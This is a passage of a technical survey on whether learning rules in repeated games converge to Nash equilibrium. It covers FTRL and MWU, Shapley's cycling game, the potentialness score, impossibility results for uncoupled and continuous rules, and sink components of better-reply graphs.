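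In harmonic games on such networks, plain FTRL with small steps moves away from every interior equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that the distance from any such equilibrium grows geometrically as long as play stays within a fixed region around that equilibrium.

### Why fast rules must forget

The constant γ can be extremely small, even in a game with two actions per player. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, study a zero-sum game in which the row player pays the column player these amounts, where δ is a small positive number:

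| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

At the only equilibrium, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ), and the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/(2 + 2δ). For δ = 0.01 these are 0.990 and 0.495. The game is harmonic because both players mix, so optimistic MWU eventually converges at a linear rate. First, however, it goes through three stages:

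- Both players start at ½. Column 2 earns more against a random row, so the column player moves towards it. The row player moves towards row 1 to avoid paying 1.
- Once the row player chooses row 1 almost always, column 1 pays more than column 2, but by at most δ per round. The column player therefore needs on the order of 1/δ rounds to come back to equilibrium. Row 1 costs less than row 2 during this time, so its lead in the row player's running total also grows to the order of 1/δ.
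- The column player then passes the equilibrium, and row 2 becomes the cheaper row. The row player must first use up row 1's lead, which again takes on the order of 1/δ rounds. In the meantime the column player moves further and further towards column 1.

At the end of the third stage, a player could gain an amount by switching that does not shrink with δ. Because δ can be arbitrarily small, no bound on how fast optimistic MWU converges can depend only on the number of actions and the range of payoffs. Cai and colleagues prove the same for optimistic FTRL with the Euclidean regularizer and several other regularizers, all with constant step sizes. They expect shrinking step sizes to make the delay worse.

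The running totals cause the trouble, as they do in the spiral games where FTRL is exponentially slow. Optimistic projected gradient ascent doesn't keep them. In every two-player zero-sum game, the possible gain with this method is at most 1/√*T* times a polynomial in the number of actions and the largest payoff. Optimistic MWU still has better regret guarantees, which grow only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

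A version of MWU with a much bolder trial step may avoid the delay. In August 2026 Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, analysed a rule whose trial step uses a very large rate ξ and whose actual update uses a small rate η. With payoff vectors *v*, each player computes

$$\hat x_a\ \propto\ x_a\,e^{\xi\,v_a(x)},\qquad x_a^{+}\ \propto\ x_a\,e^{\eta\,v_a(\hat x)}.$$

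As ξ grows, the trial strategies become best replies to current play, so each player in effect prepares for the other's strongest response. In zero-sum games the possible gain shrinks geometrically until play is close to equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique, the gain keeps shrinking geometrically to zero, at a rate that depends on the game. In experiments the rule matched optimistic gradient ascent and sometimes beat it, and old payoffs seem to lose influence faster than they do under optimistic MWU. Fasoulakis and colleagues also prove that the rule isn't no-regret, so it lacks MWU's protection against arbitrary opponents.

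## What happens in the games between, and can any rule converge in all of them?

Most finite games are neither potential nor harmonic. Their players share some interests and conflict over others. Learning settles in some of these games and ends in a cycle in others. The cycle can attract play from many different starting points, unlike the closed curves of matching pennies. Lloyd Shapley published the first example of such a cycle in 1964.

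### Shapley's game

Each cell below shows the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Row 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Shapley (1964), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, specified only how each player ranks the three outcomes, and the numbers here come from later work. In every cell at least one player can gain by switching, so no pure equilibrium exists. At the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and each earns 1 on average.

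Suppose both players use fictitious play, start at row 1 and column 3, and keep their current actions when payoff totals tie. The column player soon prefers column 2, the row player then prefers row 3, and play cycles through the six cells with nonzero payoffs.

| Cell (row, column) | Rounds | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 2–4 | 3 |
| (3, 2) | 5–13 | 9 |
| (3, 1) | 14–37 | 24 |
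| (2, 1) | 38–100 | 63 |
| (2, 3) | 101–262 | 162 |
| (1, 3) | 263–676 | 414 |
| (1, 2) | 677–1,732 | 1,056 |

Eventually each run is about 2.55 times as long as the one before. Each run therefore makes up about 61 percent of all rounds so far when it ends, and the frequencies keep swinging. After 676 rounds, the row player has chosen row 1 in 62 percent of them and row 3 in only 5 percent. In matching pennies, the runs grew by one round at a time, so the frequencies could converge.

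Over those 676 rounds the row player earns 1,163 and the column player 865, more than the 676 each would have earned at the equilibrium. Their regrets are 3 and 4, respectively.

Fictitious play can still reach the equilibrium from some starts. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) drew random mixed strategies for the first round of a representative game of this kind, and play converged about a third of the time. If the two starting strategies are similar enough, both players choose the same action in every round, and the frequency of each action approaches 1/3.

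Players who use MWU need an exact match to converge. Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues (2010), in *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, compare the players' strategies action by action. Let *r*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ be the probabilities of row *i* and column *i*, and let both players use step size η. In one round,

$$\ln\frac{r_1}{c_1}-\ln\frac{r_2}{c_2}\ \text{ grows by }\ 3\eta\,(r_1-c_1),\qquad \ln\frac{r_1}{c_1}-\ln\frac{r_3}{c_3}\ \text{ grows by }\ 3\eta\,(c_3-r_3).$$

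Suppose the ratio *r*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ is highest for action 1. Then *r*₁ exceeds *c*₁, and if the ratio is lowest for action 3, *c*₃ exceeds *r*₃. The gap between the highest and lowest ratios widens whether the lowest is for action 2 or action 3. The game treats the three actions alike, so the gap also widens when another action has the highest ratio. Only players who start with identical strategies avoid this, and they converge to the equilibrium if the step size is moderate. In contrast, the two identical drivers kept cycling, and any difference between them led to an equilibrium.

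Once the gap is large, the players switch between nearly pure strategies, and the runs between switches grow geometrically, so their time-averaged strategies don't converge either. Daskalakis and colleagues prove similar results for players who see only outcomes, or only their own payoffs.

### Cycles that attract

In Shapley's game, all starting points in a region lead to the same cycle, whereas in matching pennies play stays on the closed curve where it starts. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a test that distinguishes the two cases.

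In continuous-time fictitious play, the scores grow at constant rates as long as nobody switches. The scores at the end of a lap are therefore a matrix times the scores at its start. The cycle is stable if the matrix has a single largest eigenvalue above 1 and scores proportional to its eigenvector follow the cycle, spending positive time at each profile. In Shapley's game this eigenvalue is about 273, or 2.547 to the sixth power. In matching pennies the largest eigenvalue is 1, since every lap returns the players' leads to their earlier values.

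Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a cycle is stable under this version of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamics. Replicator players in Shapley's game pass near the six pure profiles in turn, coming closer and staying longer each time. J. S. Jordan found the same behaviour in 1993 in a game with three players and two actions each. Up to relabelling, the players are arranged in a circle and each wants to differ from the next.

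Ulrich Berger proved that if one of two players has only two actions, almost every path of fictitious play ends at a pure equilibrium or in a cycle of four profiles, and the frequencies then converge to an equilibrium. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström proved that in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium, the frequencies never converge to an equilibrium if play follows a longer cycle.

### A score for closeness to a potential game

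Shapley's game has a potential part and a harmonic part. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* uses the relative size of the two parts to predict whether learning converges. The size of a part is the square root of the sum of its squared gains over all unilateral switches, and the score is

$$P=\frac{\text{size of the potential part}}{\text{size of the potential part}+\text{size of the harmonic part}}.$$

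Potential games score 1 and uniform harmonic games score 0. Battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, scores 0.94. The coordination game plus λ times matching pennies scores √10/(√10 + 4λ), which falls to 0.44 at λ = 1, where the replicator dynamics stop converging.

The experiments sampled a million games for each number of players and actions, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Larger games scored lower on average, and their scores varied less. The players then used MWU for 2,000 rounds, starting from the uniform strategy, with step sizes that shrank only from 8 to about 5.5. A run counted as convergent if every player came within a relative loss of 10⁻⁸ of a best reply. Runs rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and usually converged in games that scored above 0.6. Random starts and smaller steps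 gave the same pattern, although runs with smaller steps converged less often.

These figures cover only games that have a strict pure equilibrium. The probability that a random game has a pure equilibrium tends to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, as the number of players or actions grows. MWU cannot converge in games without one. Games with higher scores were more likely to have a pure equilibrium.

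The same paper scored auctions and contests between two bidders who know each other's valuations:

- In an all-pay auction the highest bidder wins, but both pay their bids. It had the lowest score, and learning did not converge.
- In a first-price auction the winner pays the winning bid, and in a second-price auction the winner pays the other bid. Both scored higher, and learning converged.
- In a Tullock contest, spending more buys a larger share of the prize instead of all of it. These contests also scored higher, and learning converged.

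The all-pay auction has no pure equilibrium. Bidders outbid each other until winning is no longer worth the price, then one drops out and the bidding starts again from the bottom. When the bidders' valuations were private and could take several values, the score rose, the game had a pure equilibrium, and learning converged.

A further experiment mixed the potential and harmonic parts of each auction or contest in varying proportions. Learning began to converge at the mixture where a strict pure equilibrium appeared, and the score of that mixture differed from game to game.

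### What a high score does not prove

A single threshold cannot work for all games, as Shapley's game shows. The paper gives it a score of 0.36, which fits a version where one player earns 1 and the other 0 in six cells, and both earn 0 in the other three. If both players receive a bonus of 1 in the six cells, we get the payoffs in the table above. The bonus is a common payoff, so it adds only to the potential part, and the score rises to 0.63. A bonus of 9 raises it to 0.92, and larger bonuses bring it as close to 1 as we like. Yet the best replies never change, there is still no pure equilibrium, and under MWU the gap between the players' strategies still widens in every round.

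A game with a score of 1 can also fail the experimental test because learning is slow, as it is under FTRL in the spiral games.

In 2013 Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo measured how far a game is from a potential game by the largest difference between a player's gain from a switch and the change in the potential. They proved that when players move one at a time, best replies and a noisy version of them still converge if this distance is small.

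A small δ helps because a switch that gains *g* raises the potential by at least *g* − δ. Players who switch only for gains above δ therefore raise the potential every time, so they must eventually stop, and nobody can then gain more than δ. Players who switch for any gain may cycle, but the potential returns to its old value after each lap, so their average gain per switch is at most δ. In Shapley's game δ is 1, whatever the bonus, and every switch on the cycle gains exactly 1. With a bonus of 9, the players cycle for ever, and each switch raises a player's payoff from 9 to 10.

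These theorems do not cover players who all update at once, and players who follow the one-at-a-time rules can have positive regret. Candogan and colleagues asked whether the replicator dynamics and FTRL also tolerate small departures from a potential game. The experiments suggest, but do not prove, that they often do.

### Convergence without a potential

In a variant of matching pennies, suppose the matcher earns 1 for showing tails against tails, 0.01 for showing tails against heads, and nothing for showing heads. The other player earns 1 if the coins differ. This game has no exact or weighted potential, and it scores only 0.37. But tails is always better for the matcher, so the odds of tails grow at a rate of at least 0.01 under the replicator dynamics. The matcher ends up showing tails, and the other player learns to show heads.

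The same reasoning works in any game that players can solve by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions. Once FTRL has driven out a dominated action, the players in effect face the smaller game without it.

Another class consists of monotone games, which are most useful when players choose numbers instead of actions from a list. Let *v*ᵢ be the slope of player *i*'s payoff in that player's own choice. A game is strictly monotone if, for any two different profiles *x* and *x*′,

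$$\sum_i\big\langle v_i(x)-v_i(x'),\,x_i-x'_i\big\rangle<0.$$

For example, let two players choose numbers *x* and *y* and earn *xy* − *x*²/2 and −*xy* − *y*²/2. One wants to match the other's sign and the other wants to avoid it, as in matching pennies, but large numbers are costly. If both follow their slopes, then *ẋ* = *y* − *x* and *ẏ* = −*x* − *y*. The terms that represent the chase cancel in the squared distance from the equilibrium at zero:

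$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(x^2+y^2)=-2\,(x^2+y^2).$$

Play spirals inwards, although the game has no potential. Finite games with mixed strategies are never strictly monotone, because a player's payoff vector does not depend on that player's own strategy. In two-player zero-sum games the sum above is always zero, so play can cycle. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* points out that even first-price auctions, where learning does well in practice, do not satisfy the known conditions of this kind.

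Even when players want to coordinate, some learning rules can fail to converge. In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young construct coordination games in which rules like fictitious play never settle. Players do coordinate in the long run if they eventually forget past actions and sometimes act at random.

### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

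Every rule so far lets players adjust to their own payoffs without knowing anybody else's. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call such rules uncoupled. In 2003 they proved that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game if it runs in continuous time and the players' current strategies determine their next movement smoothly and without randomness.

We can see why in a game where three players in a circle each choose heads or tails, and each wants to differ from the next. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be their probabilities of heads. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = *z* = ½. Player 1 cares only about player 2's choice, and is indifferent between heads and tails when *y* = ½.

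1. Change the payoffs of players 2 and 3 so that player 2 is indifferent at some other value *z*₀ and player 3 at some other value *x*₀. The only equilibrium is now (*x*₀, ½, *z*₀).
2. Player 1's payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule moves player 1 exactly as before. If the rule rests at the equilibrium of every such game, player 1 must stand still whenever *y* = ½, whatever *x* and *z* are.
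3. Back in the original game, player 1's speed near the equilibrium is therefore proportional to *y* − ½. By the same argument, player 2's speed is proportional to *z* − ½ and player 3's to *x* − ½. Call the three constants *a*, *b* and *c*.
4. A small deviation that grows or shrinks at a constant rate μ must then satisfy μ³ = *abc*. If *abc* is not zero, this equation has three solutions, and at least one has a positive real part. Almost every small deviation therefore grows.

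If *abc* is zero, this calculation is inconclusive, and Hart and Mas-Colell exclude such cases by assumption. The replicator dynamics illustrate the theorem, since they spiral away from the equilibrium in this game.

According to Legacci and colleagues, Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility results also cover random rules and discrete rounds. But randomness helps if players will accept an approximate equilibrium. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell gave a random, uncoupled rule that reaches such an equilibrium with probability one.

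### Rules that may use everything

Would it help if players knew the whole game? Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, allow rules to use everybody's payoffs. They assume only that the current strategies determine future play continuously, so the rule has no randomness and no memory beyond those strategies. They show that even such a rule must fail, in a strict sense, in this game:

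| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six cells are pure equilibria: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1). Between each one and the next, one player is indifferent and can mix freely, so the equilibria form a closed loop of six segments.

The strategy space has no holes, so we can stretch a surface across this loop, like a soap film on a wire ring. If a continuous rule drew all play towards the loop and kept nearby play near it, the whole surface would eventually lie close to the loop, with its edge still running once around it. This would require tearing the surface, which a continuous rule cannot do.

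The theorem uses a strict definition of convergence. Milionis and colleagues require the chain recurrent profiles to be exactly the Nash equilibria, where a profile is chain recurrent if play could return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way. A rule that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium and stops at any equilibrium it meets will end at an equilibrium from every start, but it fails this definition in this game. Small nudges could carry play around the loop, and one more could send it across the middle to the chosen equilibrium. The profiles in the middle are then chain recurrent, although they are not equilibria.

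The game is also degenerate, meaning that its continuum of equilibria depends on exact ties between payoffs. Milionis and colleagues show that in a nondegenerate game, a rule that moves straight toward one equilibrium meets their definition. They also extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria, for a set of games of positive measure. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their numerical results cover errors up to about 0.09. But this extension requires the chain recurrent profiles to be exactly the approximate equilibria, so it does not exclude a rule that reaches some approximate equilibrium from every start.

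The remaining obstacle is computation. To head for an equilibrium, the players must first know where it is, and finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is the class of problems that could be solved quickly given a fast method for finding Nash equilibria. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that no rule with quickly computable steps converges to equilibrium in every game, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast solution. The conjecture covers even rules that take exponentially many steps.

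They prove parts of this. If a rule heads straight for an equilibrium, one step gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and they have a fast method for finding an equilibrium on a given line. So computing the step must be as hard as computing the equilibrium. They also show that a quickly computable rule cannot have a quickly computable Lyapunov function unless PPAD equals the smaller class CLS, which most researchers doubt.

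The full conjecture looks harder to prove. The usual method would be to query a supposed convergent rule at various profiles and extract an equilibrium from its answers. Biggar and colleagues show that an adversary can answer with tiny steps in a direction anyone could compute, and afterwards extend these answers to a convergent rule. The queries then give no information about where the equilibria are.

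### Sinks in place of equilibria

Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2019 predicting where learning ends up, whether or not that is an equilibrium. The natural candidates are attractors, which are sets that draw in all play from some region around them and contain no smaller set that does so.

Attractors are hard to compute, but the better-reply graph gives an approximation. Its nodes are the pure profiles, and an arrow leads from one profile to another if a single player can move from the first to the second without lowering their own payoff. A sink component is a group of profiles that are all reachable from one another, with no arrow leading out. Every finite game has at least one.

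| Game | Sink components |
|---|---|
| Coordination game | (A, A) and (B, B), separately |
| Matching pennies | all four profiles together |
| Shapley's game | the six cells that pay something |

In a potential game without ties, the sink components are exactly the pure equilibria. A two-player zero-sum game has only one sink component, and Biggar and Shames (2025) recall in *Preference graphs* that it determines the single attractor of the replicator dynamics.

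Every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink component, so the number of attractors is finite. Researchers had conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one and that each sink component belongs to an attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved this conjecture in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*.

Their three-player counterexample contains a small game in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone earns 1 if the number of ones is odd and nothing otherwise. From (0, 0, 0), one player can gain by switching to 1, and after that nobody wants to move. No path in this small graph leads to (1, 1, 1). But if all three players choose 1 with the same probability *w*, the replicator dynamics give

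$$\dot w=w(1-w)(1-2w)^2.$$

*w* rises towards ½ from just above 0, and towards 1 from just above ½. An attractor that contains (0, 0, 0) must therefore also contain the midpoint and (1, 1, 1). Biggar and Papadimitriou add actions that put (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) in different sink components. The resulting game has two sink components but only one attractor.

The correspondence holds in many cases. In a two-player game, if the 2-by-2 games at the edge of a sink component satisfy a certain condition, the component's profiles and the mixtures that use only those profiles form an attractor. The 2026 paper on limit cycles proves the same conclusion for every sink component that is a simple cycle, with any number of players and any payoffs consistent with the arrows. This result covers Shapley's and Jordan's games.

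An attractor can also be larger than the set that players actually approach. Suppose again that the matcher in matching pennies has a third action that always loses ½. Play that starts in the interior always abandons this action. But losing ½ is better than losing 1, so arrows lead to the third action from the profiles where the matcher loses 1. All six profiles therefore form one sink component, and the attractor is the whole strategy space. Biggar and Papadimitriou suggest that a weaker definition of convergence might give sharper predictions in such games.

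Finding the sink components takes time almost linear in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. For many games with a shorter description, even basic questions about the sink components are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.
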